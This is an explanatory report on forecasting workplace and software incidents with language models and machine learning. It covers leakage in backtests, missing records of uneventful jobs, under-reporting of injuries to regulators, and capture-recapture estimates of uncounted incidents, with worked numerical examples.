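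Deciding the cases again wouldn't help with incident records, because their recorded outcomes are usually correct. Hiding the outcomes could help with a probability forecast, but a hazard list needs them, since an outcome such as a worker's collapse is often how a reader learns that the conditions were dangerous. A system could make the two forecasts separately, using full records for the hazard list and a calculated base rate for the probability.

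Examples of safe jobs might help more than accident reports. In *Affective-ROPTester* (2025), language models estimated the risk of an eye disease in premature babies. Without examples, Qwen-2.5 was right about 93 per cent of the high-risk cases but only 5 per cent of the low-risk ones, because it rated almost every baby as high-risk. Adding labelled examples to the prompt reduced this bias considerably, as did asking the model to reason step by step. If models overestimate the risk of work plans in the same way, a few records of routine jobs, such as uneventful pit entries, could make their forecasts more accurate, while a handful of accident reports could fuel the bias.

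### Leakage in backtests

Researchers often can't wait for events to happen, so they run a backtest. They give the system a question from the past, allow it only the information available at the time, and compare its forecast with what happened. If later information gets in, which is called temporal leakage, the forecast looks better than it should.

Leaks of later information are very common in web searches, even when the results are filtered by date. El Lahib and colleagues searched Google for material on 393 past questions, using its date filter to exclude pages from after each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41 per cent, at least one page gave the answer directly. One leaking page was a database of missile launches, first published in 2017 and updated through 2023, which passed a filter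 set to 2021. In a test on 93 questions, gpt-oss-120b's Brier score improved from 0.242 with leak-free pages to 0.108 with pages that had strong leaks.

Incident reports can leak the answer in the same way. Suppose a worker collapsed in a valve pit on 10 March 2023, and researchers want to test whether a system could have forecast this from the work plan. They remove every record dated 10 March or later. One remaining record describes a near miss in the same pit in February, when a gas alarm sounded and the crew climbed out. In May, investigators added a note to it, saying that rotting mud had released the gas and that a worker had since collapsed there. The record kept its February date, so it was not removed. The system finds it, predicts toxic gas from the mud, and is given full credit for a prediction it copied from the May note.

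Deleting every record that anyone later edited would cause the opposite error, because it would remove the original February text, which a planner could have read. The researchers need a copy of the database as it stood on 9 March. They would also have to add the date limit themselves, since the HARNESS search formulas don't use dates.

Leaks can also come from the model's training data, which may include a public report of the collapse. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that telling a model to ignore later events fails, because the model can't reliably identify which of its knowledge is too recent. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating how much such knowledge lowers the measured error and adjusting the score. The effect wasn't visible in the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested, which scored slightly worse on questions that resolved before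 2025 than on those from mid-2025 onwards, though the older questions may have been harder.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025, before what would have been her 100th birthday, could include the question only if she had already died, so the answer had to be "no". They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used. The flaw would be much worse in a hazard backtest if researchers took all their work plans from accident files, because a system that predicted an accident every time would always be right.

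Search software can also leak information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results still featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Likewise, an embedding model trained after a famous accident might rank early warnings of it higher than a search at the time would have.

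Hazard researchers can avoid most of these problems by forecasting real jobs before they start. They would get results sooner than researchers who forecast elections, which may take a year to resolve, because a valve job is usually finished the same day. A water department could save the system's forecast each morning and compare it with the crew's air tests that evening.

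## What can be predicted from accidents alone, without records of uneventful work?

A water department that logs every pit entry can calculate its rate of incidents per entry. A company that keeps only accident reports can't. Most of the databases that hazard-forecasting systems search consist of accident reports, so they can show what tends to happen when a job goes wrong, but not how likely each job is to do so compared with others.

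### Hand tools and cranes

Suppose a contractor did 100,000 jobs with hand tools and 2,000 with cranes, and its accident file for the same period contains 120 injuries from the hand-tool jobs and 20 from the crane jobs. The crane jobs had about eight times as many injuries per job, but someone who saw only the accident file would probably conclude that hand tools are more dangerous.

| Type of job | Injuries | Jobs | Injuries per 1,000 jobs |
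|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | 120 | 100,000 | 1.2 |
| Crane | 20 | 2,000 | 10 |

A crane job is more than eight times as likely to end in an injury as a hand-tool job, although hand tools hurt more people in total. The accident file is therefore useful to someone who buys gloves for the whole company, but it misleads a supervisor who wants to know how risky tomorrow's lift is.

Bayes' rule shows what the supervisor is missing. The vertical bar means "given":

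P(injury | crane) = P(crane | injury) × P(injury) / P(crane)

The accident file gives only the first term on the right, the share of injuries that involved a crane, which is 20/140, or 0.143. The other two terms require a count of all jobs. If the contractor did only these 102,000 jobs, and no job had more than one injury, then P(injury) is 140/102,000, or 0.00137, and P(crane) is 2,000/102,000, or 0.0196. The result is 0.01, or 10 injuries per 1,000 crane jobs.

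Comparing two types of job takes less information. When we divide the formula for cranes by the one for hand tools, the overall injury rate cancels out:

risk ratio = (20/120) × (100,000/2,000) = 8.3

To rank the two types of work, the contractor therefore needs only the ratio of hand-tool jobs to crane jobs, which even a rough survey could supply. Without that ratio, retrieval-augmented generation has the same problem as a human reader. If a plan involves both types of work and the search matches both equally well, it will return about six hand-tool reports for every crane report.

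### What kind of harm, given an accident

Some forecasts don't need records of uneventful jobs. If 8 of the 20 crane injuries on file were crushed hands, those records alone support a forecast that an injury on a crane job has a 40 per cent chance of being a crushed hand. Construction researchers have mostly made forecasts of this kind.

Tixier and Hallowell (2016), in *Application of machine learning to construction injury prediction*, started with 5,298 injury reports from more than 470 contractors. Their software searched each report for 80 attributes, which are basic features of the work such as a ladder, welding or a slippery surface. They dropped 900 reports in which it found none. They then trained models built from decision trees to predict the outcome of each accident from its attributes, and scored the forecasts like this:

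skill = 1 − (model's error / reference error)

The scores compare each model with a forecast that always gives the base rate of each outcome. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the base rates. The better of the two model types averaged 0.436 for the source of energy, such as gravity or heat, 0.324 for the injured body part and 0.236 for the type of injury. Both types did worse than the base rates on severity. Tixier and Hallowell suggest that chance may largely determine severity, since a worker who slips on ice may twist an ankle or suffer a head injury.

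The same software had extracted the attributes and most of the outcomes from the same text, so its errors could have created false patterns. Baker, Hallowell and Tixier (2019), in *AI-based Prediction of Independent Construction Safety Outcomes from Universal Attributes*, removed this problem by using outcomes that safety professionals had entered separately. They also had far more data, over 90,000 reports from an oil and gas company. The table gives the mean F1 score, based on this formula:

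F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Forecast | Best model (out of 100) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of injury | 55.7 | 21.8 |
| Type of incident, such as a fall | 42.8 | 15.7 |
| Body part | 37.7 | 15.7 |
| Severity | 59.0 | 44.3 |

The models clearly beat random guessing, though by a smaller margin on severity. Severity had only two categories, with first-aid injuries in one and injuries that needed medical treatment or restricted the person's work in the other. The best model identified about 58 per cent of the more serious injuries (its recall), and about 27 per cent of its predictions of a more serious injury were right (its precision). The published table gives these two figures the other way round, but its labels for precision and recall must be swapped. Random guesses should have a precision equal to the share of injuries that were more serious, about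 15 per cent, and the table lists that figure as their recall.

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,938 reports, including 288 serious injuries, in which the model flagged 609 reports and caught 166 of the serious injuries. Flagging the same number of reports at random would have caught about 31 per cent of the serious injuries, so the model did 1.8 times as well as chance.

The scores behind these averages also vary widely by body part. For eye injuries, the best F1 score was 83.1, but for hand injuries the same model scored 20.2, against 18.6 for guessing. Planners probably don't need software to know that grinding can injure an eye, but they might well want help predicting injuries to hands, which are at risk in many kinds of work and were injured far more often in this dataset than upper arms or heads.

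Severity may depend largely on how much energy is present. In the model from Baker and colleagues, the attributes most predictive of a serious injury included machinery, powered tools and electricity, while nails and small particles predicted injuries needing only first aid. The Construction Industry Institute's 2016 report *Precursors of High-impact, Low-frequency Events, Including Fatalities* tested this idea on 505 injury cases. Researchers estimated the energy from the weights, heights and speeds in each case report, using only the conditions before the accident. Very few deaths or near-deaths involved less than 1,500 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of an average-sized man eight feet above the ground. A planner can estimate the energy in a new job and use it to forecast severity without knowing how many similar jobs went well.

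Baker and colleagues argue that knowing the likely kind of harm is probably more useful than knowing the chance of an accident, because a crew can then take the right precautions whether or not an accident happens. This is reasonable for cheap precautions such as gloves. But a company with ten jobs tomorrow and only one safety officer needs to know which job is most likely to have a serious accident, so that it can decide where to send the officer.

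They also suggest that crews list attributes and let a model infer the dangers, since research has found that workers fail to identify over half of hazards before work begins. Writing "drill, scaffold, wind" is easier than imagining what could go wrong. Their study didn't test this with crews, though, and there is reason to think the models would do worse on work plans than on accident reports.

### When the report gives away the answer

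An invented accident report might read: "A worker unbolted a valve. Trapped pressure blew out the gasket, and hot water burned his face." A model can predict the injured body part from this report just by finding the word "face". It could score almost perfectly on such reports and still be useless on a work plan, which would include the step "unbolt the valve" but no description of an injury.

This problem, called outcome leakage, happens in practice. Baker and colleagues say that their earlier deep-learning models, which were trained on whole narratives, sometimes "cheat" by using the parts that describe the outcome. They also criticise four earlier studies for using outcomes as inputs. One, which Hallowell co-wrote, predicted whether an accident was fatal partly from whether someone had fallen from a roof, which nobody can know before the job.

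Attributes are meant to prevent such leaks because they describe conditions that people can observe before an accident, but some leaks remain. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a worker trips on a cable while carrying timber to his truck, and the software infers the attribute "object on the floor" from the trip. A model that then uses this attribute to predict a trip is relying partly on information from the accident itself.

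Similarly, Tixier and Hallowell's model correctly predicted exposure to a harmful substance from the single attribute "insect", giving it a 93 per cent chance. But hardly anyone would list an insect in a work plan, and the accident report presumably mentioned one because it had stung someone.

Accident reports also often omit details that seem unrelated to the accident. A report about a cut finger will mention the knife but probably not the ladder leaning on a nearby wall, whereas a plan lists both if the crew will use both. A model trained on reports has therefore learned from attributes that someone chose with the accident in mind, so its scores on other reports probably overstate how well it would do on plans.

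Researchers could measure part of this gap. Tixier and Hallowell separate the attributes that planners can identify before construction from those that appear only during the work, such as poor visibility or an object on the floor. Rerunning the test without the second group would show how much the forecasts depended on it.

### Adding the jobs that went well

Even a perfectly clean set of accident reports can't show what makes an accident different from an ordinary day. Suppose that in 60 per cent of a company's serious accidents, the crew had never worked together before. This sounds like a warning about new crews. But if new crews also did 60 per cent of the uneventful jobs, they were no more dangerous than established ones. If they did only 20 per cent of the uneventful jobs, their odds of a serious accident were six times as high:

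odds ratio = (0.6/0.4) / (0.2/0.8) = 6

The accident reports would be identical in both cases.

In *Predicting Serious Injury and Fatality Exposure Using Machine Learning in Construction Projects* (2024), Oguz Erkal, Hallowell and colleagues collected data on both successes and failures and trained models to distinguish conditions that exposed workers to serious injury from conditions in which safety had succeeded. Data on both gave more reliable predictions than data on failures alone. The most influential factors included how much experience the crew had working together, how well the supervisor knew the crew and how many workers the supervisor was responsible for.

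These factors matter for AI systems that compare texts, because work plans seldom include how long a crew has worked together. A system can't match a plan to past accidents on a fact that neither document contains. However, the study predicted dangerous conditions rather than injuries, and a model that predicts those conditions well may be worse at predicting who gets hurt.

The Construction Industry Institute tested people instead of models. Its research team aimed for a ratio of three uneventful high-energy jobs to one near miss to one serious injury or death, and collected 26 cases from ten trades in six countries. Professionals then predicted which cases had gone wrong, using a questionnaire about warning signs and their own intuition. They did significantly better than chance, and most of their errors were on the side of caution. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The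 planned mix also made accidents and near misses two-fifths of the cases, so the test can't show how many false alarms the method would raise on an ordinary site.

The same project found that the warning signs before deaths and severe injuries were indistinguishable from those before high-energy near misses. If this holds more widely, researchers with too few serious accidents to train a model can add near misses to the data. Near misses can't replace uneventful jobs, though, because they also involve some safety problem, as Baker and colleagues point out.

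### When a company logs every job

Unlike construction companies, software companies keep records of uneventful work. They store every change to their code, including the vast majority that cause no trouble, and investigators can often trace a failure to the change that caused it. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) used such records at Meta to forecast which changes would cause severe incidents for users.

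They trained their models on 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused severe incidents, then tested them on 181,052 later changes, which had caused 305 severe incidents. Each model ranked the changes by risk, and the researchers checked how many incidents the company would have caught by holding back the riskiest changes for another look. Holding back 5 per cent of changes at random would catch about 5 per cent of incidents, so a model that catches 18.7 per cent does 3.7 times as well as chance. The table gives this gain in brackets.

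| Model | Riskiest 5% held back | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (baseline) | 18.7% (3.7×) | 27.9% (2.8×) | 84.6% (1.7×) |
| iDiffLlama-13B, embeddings only | 12.1% (2.4×) | 22.6% (2.3×) | 75.7% (1.5×) |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% (4.7×) | 35.7% (3.6×) | 83.0% (1.7×) |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% (5.2×) | 42.3% (4.2×) | 88.5% (1.8×) |

The baseline is a simple formula that adds up about a dozen weighted features of each change, including the number of files it touches, the author's experience and whether those files have been involved in a severe incident before. That last feature is a record of past incidents, and it can contribute to a probability here because the model was also trained on all the changes to such files that led to no incident.

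The language models beat the baseline only after fine-tuning on changes labelled by outcome. When Abreu and colleagues instead passed a language model's embeddings to a small separate classifier, the results were worse than the baseline at every level. General knowledge of what a text is about doesn't seem to be enough to judge its risk, which is a bad sign for hazard systems that rely on off-the-shelf embeddings. In another part of Meta, the fine-tuned iDiffLlama caught 21.9 per cent of 160 incidents at the 5 per cent level, compared with 11.9 per cent for the regression in use there.

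Even a good ranking raises many false alarms. At the 5 per cent level, the baseline would hold back about 9,050 changes and catch 57 incidents, so only one held change in 159 would have caused a severe incident, though this is much higher than the overall rate of one in 594. An incident counts as caught if the change that caused it is held back. A developer could still release that change after the restrictions end, so the figures don't show how many incidents the system would prevent.

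*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study from Amazon's Prime Video, used 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that hadn't. XGBoost, a decision-tree model, caught 79 per cent of the risky changes, and 93 per cent of its warnings were right, for an F1 score of 0.846 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model, caught nearly as many when prompted with six examples, but only 16 per cent of its warnings were right, for an F1 score of 0.261.

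The six examples were past changes, three risky and three safe, so this is also a small test of how much seeing past cases helps a language model. Without them, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.231. On a second dataset, from the open-source Apache projects, the examples lowered its score slightly, from 0.230 to 0.222. The researchers chose the examples at random, and matched ones might have helped more. But a model trained on thousands of labelled changes did far better than a language model given six examples. Sonnet 4.5 came closer than its predecessor, and newer language models may narrow the gap further.

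XGBoost's score probably overstates how well it predicts risky changes. Kurup and colleagues split the data without regard to date, so the model could be trained on changes made after the ones it was tested on. The risky changes also came from the 40 software packages with the most incidents. If the safe changes came from a wider range of packages, the model may have learned partly to recognise packages rather than risk.

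An engineer can't tell from a risk score what to fix. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried to address this at Meta by highlighting the two blocks of code that the model had weighted most heavily. These blocks covered the lines that caused the outage 54 per cent of the time, and engineers had to read an average of only 26 per cent of the changed lines. A similar tool for work plans could highlight the steps that deserve the most discussion. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the highlighted code explains how the model reached its score, so a crew couldn't assume that the other steps were safe.

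### From code to valve pits

An employer could copy the method fairly directly by saving every work plan before the job, recording the outcome even when nothing happened, training a model on older jobs and testing it on newer ones. The employer could then use the model to choose which jobs get a second supervisor.

The gains might be disappointing, because a single employer has so few incidents. The water department in the earlier example had 4 incidents in 2,000 pit entries. If a model ranked those entries as well as Meta's baseline ranks code, sending a second supervisor to the 100 entries it ranked riskiest would cover, on average, less than one of the four incidents. Training such a model would be even harder. At one incident in 500 entries, the department would need nearly a million entries to collect as many incidents as Meta had in its training data. Many departments would have to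 pool their records and describe their jobs in compatible ways.

A work plan also describes a job less completely than a code change describes what will run. Meta's model takes the exact code as input, but a plan may leave out the mud around the valve, and the crew may depart from it once they see the pit. Even a very capable model can't recover facts that nobody wrote down, although it could prompt the supervisor for them.

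Mistakes also differ in their consequences. A software company can often undo a bad change, so it may tolerate missing four out of five severe incidents at its lightest setting, whereas a death in a pit can't be undone. An employer could reasonably use a ranking to assign extra checks, but a crew should never skip testing the air because its job ranked low.

### Filling in the denominator

Few employers have a complete record of uneventful work, but many could build a partial one from existing documents. Work orders are probably the best place to start, because maintenance departments often create one for each job. The number of orders for valve replacements, for example, gives a denominator for that task's accident rate. One order may cover several tasks, though, and crews may do emergency repairs before anyone writes an order. Orders may also omit equipment such as cranes. A language model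 could extract the tasks and equipment from thousands of orders, much as Tixier and Hallowell's software did with injury reports.

The employer should train the model on the work order or plan for every job, and use the accident file only to label which jobs went wrong. This would keep the accident narratives, which can leak the outcome, out of the model's input. If the model were trained on accident reports for the bad jobs and work orders for the good ones, it could separate them by words such as "hospital" or by the style of the document.

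Hours worked are easy to get from payroll, but they usually don't show what people were doing. They can also change the ranking. Suppose each hand-tool job takes one hour of work and each crane job takes ten:

| Type of job | Injuries | Hours worked | Injuries per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | 120 | 100,000 | 1.2 |
| Crane | 20 | 20,000 | 1.0 |

A crane job is over eight times as likely to injure someone as a job with hand tools, but an hour of crane work is slightly safer than an hour with hand tools. The rate per job is more useful to a supervisor planning one lift, while the rate per hour is more useful for comparing trades. The rate per hour is also a poor basis for forecasts at small employers, because injury rates become stable only after millions of hours of work, and sometimes hundreds of millions, according to Bayona and colleagues.

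If an employer can't record every uneventful job, it can sample some. Tixier and Hallowell propose observing site conditions at random times, and Baker and colleagues suggest looking in site diaries and daily plans. Even a small sample could correct the contractor's impression of hand tools and cranes. Among 510 random jobs, about 10 would involve a crane, give or take 3. The estimated risk ratio would usually fall between about 6 and 12, which is imprecise but enough to show that crane jobs are riskier.

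A sample can also give probabilities if the employer knows what share of the uneventful jobs it covers:

true odds = odds in the sample × share of uneventful jobs sampled

Suppose the contractor keeps the records of all 20 crane jobs with injuries and samples 20 of the 1,980 without. Half the jobs in the data then ended in an injury, so the odds of injury are 1 to 1, and a model trained without a correction would estimate the average risk of a crane job at about 50 per cent. Because the sample includes only 1 in 99 of the uneventful jobs, dividing these odds by 99 gives the true odds of 1 to 99, or 10 jobs with injuries per 1,000.

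This correction works only if the sampling is random. If observers visit sites only on dry days, every rainy job in the data will be one that ended in an injury, and the model will predict a very high risk of injury in rain. Sampling uneventful jobs also can't make up for unreported injuries, because the jobs where they happened would be counted as uneventful.

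## Which incidents never reach the database?

From 2016 to 2018, Michigan employers reported to the state's safety regulator that 575 workers had lost all or part of a finger, toe or limb on the job. In *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance* (2024), Reilly, Wang and Rosenman matched those reports with hospital records and found another 791 such workers whose employers had reported nothing, although the law required a report within 24 hours. Amputations are among the hardest injuries to overlook, and less visible incidents have many more chances to drop out before they become searchable records.

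### From a dizzy spell to a record

US employers don't have to report near misses to OSHA, and some are never recognised. A worker who feels dizzy in the valve pit, climbs out and recovers in the fresh air may blame the heat and never realise that the air was bad. Employers usually have to report an injury only if it leads to a hospital admission or an amputation, which excludes many painful injuries. Of the 1,153 amputations that Michigan hospitals recorded, only 126 involved an overnight stay, so a worker who nearly lost a finger would rarely have qualified. The admission also has to come within 24 hours of the accident, but some gases, such as nitrogen dioxide, can inflame the lungs so slowly that the worker reaches hospital too late to count.

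If the incident does qualify, somebody has to report it. According to *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data*, from the US public health agency CDC, employers may not report because they don't know about the rule or the injury, doubt that work caused it, or want to keep their insurance costs down. Workers also keep quiet. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018) cites interviews in which employees named fear of reprisal and disciplinary programmes as the main causes of under-reporting. The basic fine for breaking the rule was only $5,000, and the auditors found that OSHA should have fined 17 of 21 late reporters in their sample but had not.

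The next filter is the investigation, which can record the wrong cause. OSHA can inspect the site or leave the employer to investigate. In the first 28 months of the current rule, employers carried out 14,834 investigations and OSHA made 10,475 inspections. OSHA checked none of the employers' investigations for accuracy and completeness. An employer may sincerely write "worker fainted in hot weather" when the cause was bad air, because by then it is too late to test the air the worker was breathing.

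Someone then has to code the report, and a fainting fit coded as heat illness won't appear in a search for toxic gas. Software also miscodes reports. The networks in AISA, the highway construction system, chose the same event code as the official record for 75 per cent of severe injuries and the same source of injury for 69 per cent. Later changes to a coding system can add more mismatches. Finally, the narrative has to include details that a search can match. "Employee became ill at job site" mentions no pit, valve or gas, so its embedding won't be close to that of the plan for a valve job.

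### How much is missing?

The official who ran OSHA when the severe injury rule took effect estimated that employers failed to report perhaps 50 per cent or more of severe injuries. The Office of Inspector General also cites a Massachusetts study in which employers had reported 38 of the 120 most serious amputations in workers' compensation claims. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) found that employers in Michigan had failed to report 1,627 of 2,887 hospital stays, or 56 per cent. The same employers sent in 257 reports that didn't qualify, including heart attacks and car crashes.

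The main US injury statistics come from a different source, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) linked individual survey records from six states to workers' compensation claims and estimated that the survey had recorded between 51 and 76 per cent of injuries that kept people off work for more than a few days. The Bureau's *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* accepts that such studies suggest an undercount, but adds that estimates vary widely by method and state and that other research finds only a small one.

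A uniform shortfall would be easy to correct. If employers reported half of every kind of injury, a planner could double all the counts and the ranking of hazards would stay the same. In Michigan, however, the share of amputations that employers reported depended heavily on the cause:

| Cause of amputation | All known cases | Reported by employers | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 62 | 13 | 21% |
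| Food slicers, mixers and grinders | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Forklifts | 36 | 24 | 67% |
| Chains and hoists | 35 | 24 | 69% |

Knives caused more amputations than forklifts, but employers reported nearly twice as many from forklifts. This is probably because reporting rates differed between the workplaces where these accidents happened. Manufacturers reported 60 per cent of their amputations, but hotels and restaurants reported only 13 per cent. Employers with at least 250 staff reported 68 per cent, and those with ten or fewer reported 18 per cent.

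Differences like these could also change which industry looks more dangerous in OSHA's 2024 figures, which show 21.1 severe injuries per 100,000 workers in construction and 25.3 in utilities. In Michigan, employers reported 38.2 per cent of hospital stays in construction and 61.3 per cent in utilities. If those shares held nationally, the corrected rates would be about 55 for construction and 41 for utilities. But the reporting share for utilities comes from only 31 cases, and its margin of error is wide enough that utilities could still have the higher rate.

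Unreported incidents may also be the ones a planner most needs to know about. After amputations in Michigan, inspectors visited 76 workplaces whose employers had not reported the injury and 251 whose employers had. The hazard was still there at 70 per cent of the non-reporting workplaces and 50 per cent of the reporting ones, even though inspectors typically reached the non-reporting workplaces about 100 days later. Inspectors chose workplaces with severe injuries and correctable hazards, so these percentages may not apply to other workplaces.

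### Voluntary reports

NASA's aviation scheme avoids the legal threshold by letting pilots and others report anything they think compromised safety. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection probably brings in many reports that a compulsory scheme would never get. It probably also skews the database towards accidental rule-breaking, because a pilot who meets a hazard without breaking a rule gains no protection by reporting it.

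The scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Flying didn't become 22 times as dangerous, and air traffic grew far less than that, so most of the rise must reflect people's willingness to report and the ease of doing so online. This supports the FAA's warning against using the reports to estimate distributions or trends. After reports are submitted, NASA's analysts decide which ones get a full analysis and a place in the public database. Software that searches this database therefore covers only some of the reports, which themselves cover only some of the incidents.

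### When writing style decides

Poor narratives are a problem for any text search, so Smetana and colleagues built a score for how much usable information a narrative contains. They trained small neural networks on OSHA's severe injury reports to assign four codes: the event, the source of the injury, its nature and the body part. A network that puts nearly all its probability on one code has presumably found what it needed in the text. For each field, the score is

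determinacy = 1 − H / log C, where H = −Σ p log p

C is the number of possible codes, p is the probability the network gives each code, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. With four possible codes, complete confidence in one gives a score of 1, an even split between two gives 0.5, and an even split among all four gives 0. A field also gets 0 if the network's choice is "nonclassifiable". The quality score is the average of the four fields' scores.

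The researchers then tested the networks on narratives of deaths in highway construction. The training data had included no deaths, and the new narratives tended to be more detailed and sometimes more convoluted.

| | Severe injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives | 15,439 | 1,197 |
| Mean quality score | 0.812 | 0.811 |
| Median quality score | 0.832 | 0.750 |
| Share scoring 0.90 or more | 20% | 42% |

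The scores for deaths and severe injuries are not comparable, even though their means are almost identical. For deaths, the networks' labels for the event and the source had average determinacies of 0.98 and 0.99, which is nearly certain. In a sample of 100 deaths, however, those labels matched a researcher's only 54 and 62 per cent of the time. The labels for severe injuries had lower determinacy but were correct more often. The networks also frequently labelled the nature of the injury "nonclassifiable" in fatal cases. A narrative with three fields near 1 and one at 0 scores about 0.75, which is the median for deaths.

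Smetana and colleagues present the score as preliminary and as an aid for people writing reports. They concede that it mostly measures the networks' confidence, which is a poor guide to the quality of an unfamiliar kind of text. But a company with a million untidy records might use such a score as a filter. If it kept only narratives that scored at least 0.8, it would keep more than half of the severe injuries and lose at least half of the deaths. With a cut-off of 0.9, it would keep 42 per cent of the deaths and only 20 per cent of the injuries. The company could make deaths look rarer or more common by moving the cut-off, because the score depends on how people write about deaths and injuries.

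### Hazards that crews always control

Some incidents are missing because they never happened. Suppose crews know that pits beside sewers can hold toxic gas, so they ventilate and test the air every time, but nobody has thought about the heavy pit lids, which crush fingers. All the numbers here are invented:

| Hazard | Injuries per 1,000 entries with no control | Share that crews prevent | Injuries per 1,000 entries on file |
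|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas | 50 | 99% | 0.5 |
| Pit lid | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The file contains ten lid injuries for every gas injury, although gas would injure ten times as many people as lids if crews took no precautions against either. A system that learns from frequency will therefore rate gas as the smaller hazard. That rating is correct only if the crew ventilates, so a supervisor who leaves the fan in the van because of it would put the crew in danger.

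To avoid this mistake, the system needs data on which controls were in place on each job, including jobs where nothing happened. Even then, if every crew in the data ventilated, a model can't learn from injury records alone what would happen without ventilation. The air-test log is more informative because a failed test shows that the gas was there, even if nobody breathed it.

### Warnings that prevent their own evidence

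A forecast, like a long-established control, can keep an incident out of the database by helping to prevent it. In 2023, NASA passed on a safety warning about taxiway markings and signs at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that nobody would mistake the pavement for an area in use. If the new X works, the incident won't happen, and the warning will look like a false alarm when it is later checked against the incident file.

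This can also distort a Brier score. Suppose a system gives each of 100 jobs a 20 per cent chance of an incident, which is correct without extra precautions. If the crews had ignored the forecasts, about 20 jobs would have had incidents and the system would have scored 0.160. Instead, they add a control that prevents nine in ten incidents, so only two jobs have incidents and the system scores 0.052. A rival that gave every job a 2 per cent chance would score 0.020. The rival looks far more accurate, but if the crews had relied on its forecasts and not added the control, there would have been about 18 more incidents.

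Retraining makes the problem worse, because the system learns from the two incidents that these jobs are safe and stops warning about them. Crews may then drop the control, and the incidents return. One remedy is to make two forecasts for each job, with and without the proposed control, and score only the one that matches what the crew did. Another is to forecast something that happens before the crew can react. For example, if the system predicts bad air, the first gas reading shows whether it was right before anyone switches on a fan.

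### Counting events that nobody listed

When two incomplete lists cover the same events, their overlap gives a clue to how many events are on neither. Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count wild animals by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. Suppose an employer's file has 80 injuries, a local clinic's has 60, and 24 appear in both. The clinic caught 24 of the employer's 80, or 30 per cent. If it also caught 30 per cent of all injuries, its 60 cases imply a total of 200:

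total = 80 × 60 / 24 = 200

The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 24 = 116 different injuries, so 84 are on neither.

| | In clinic's file | Not in clinic's file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In employer's file | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Not in employer's file | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

For the Michigan amputations, the employers' list had 575 cases, the hospitals' list had 1,153, and 362 were on both. The formula gives a total of 1,831, with 465 on neither list. Reilly and colleagues used a more elaborate model and also got 465, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 370 to 561. If they are right, employers reported only 31 per cent of all amputations, compared with 42 per cent of those on at least one list.

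The method assumes independence, which means that being on one list doesn't change an injury's chance of being on the other. This is often false. Boden and Ozonoff point out that the same person may fill in the government survey and file the compensation claims, and that an injury the worker never mentions will hardly ever reach either. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and the formula gives too low a total. The strength of the link can be expressed as an odds ratio, which compares the odds that an injury is on one list when it is on the other with the odds when it isn't:

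number on neither list = odds ratio × 56 × 36 / 24

An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent and gives an estimate of 84 injuries missing from both. An odds ratio of 3 gives 252, which brings the total, including recorded injuries, to 368. In New Mexico, where Boden and Ozonoff's estimate of the survey's coverage was lowest, the estimate fell from 51 per cent with an odds ratio of 1 to 37 per cent with an odds ratio of 5. Researchers can't determine the correct ratio from two lists alone, so they need a third list or a further assumption. Assuming independence can also make the estimate of missing injuries too high. If the employer treats some injuries in-house and sends only the rest to the clinic, the lists will overlap less than independent lists would.

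A mixture of serious and minor injuries can break the assumption even when the two record-keepers never speak to each other:

| Injuries | True number | Employer's file | Clinic's file | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 30 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Minor | 280 | 56 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 310 | 80 | 60 | 24 |

The formula gives the right answer for each row of injuries separately, but it gives 200 instead of 310 for the combined lists. This is because serious injuries tend to be on both lists, which inflates the overlap. Researchers can correct for such differences if they have recorded them. Boden and Ozonoff adjusted for industry, employer size, type of injury and several other factors, and their estimates barely changed.

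Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If misspelt names hide 6 of the 24 matches, the estimated total rises from 200 to 267. NASA removes names and other identifying details from its reports, which protects the people who file them but makes this kind of matching very difficult. Even a perfect estimate can't recover the missing narratives, and it leaves out events that had no chance of reaching either list, such as the dizzy spell that the worker put down to the heat.

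### One record or a fair sample

For a hazard list, which needs only one clear report of each hazard, many of these gaps do little harm. Employers reported only 21 per cent of Michigan's known knife amputations, but if each report is an independent event, the chance that at least one of ten such accidents reaches the file is

1 − 0.79¹⁰ = 0.91

The exception is a kind of incident that always fails the same filter, such as lung damage that appears two days later, which never reaches the database however many times it happens.

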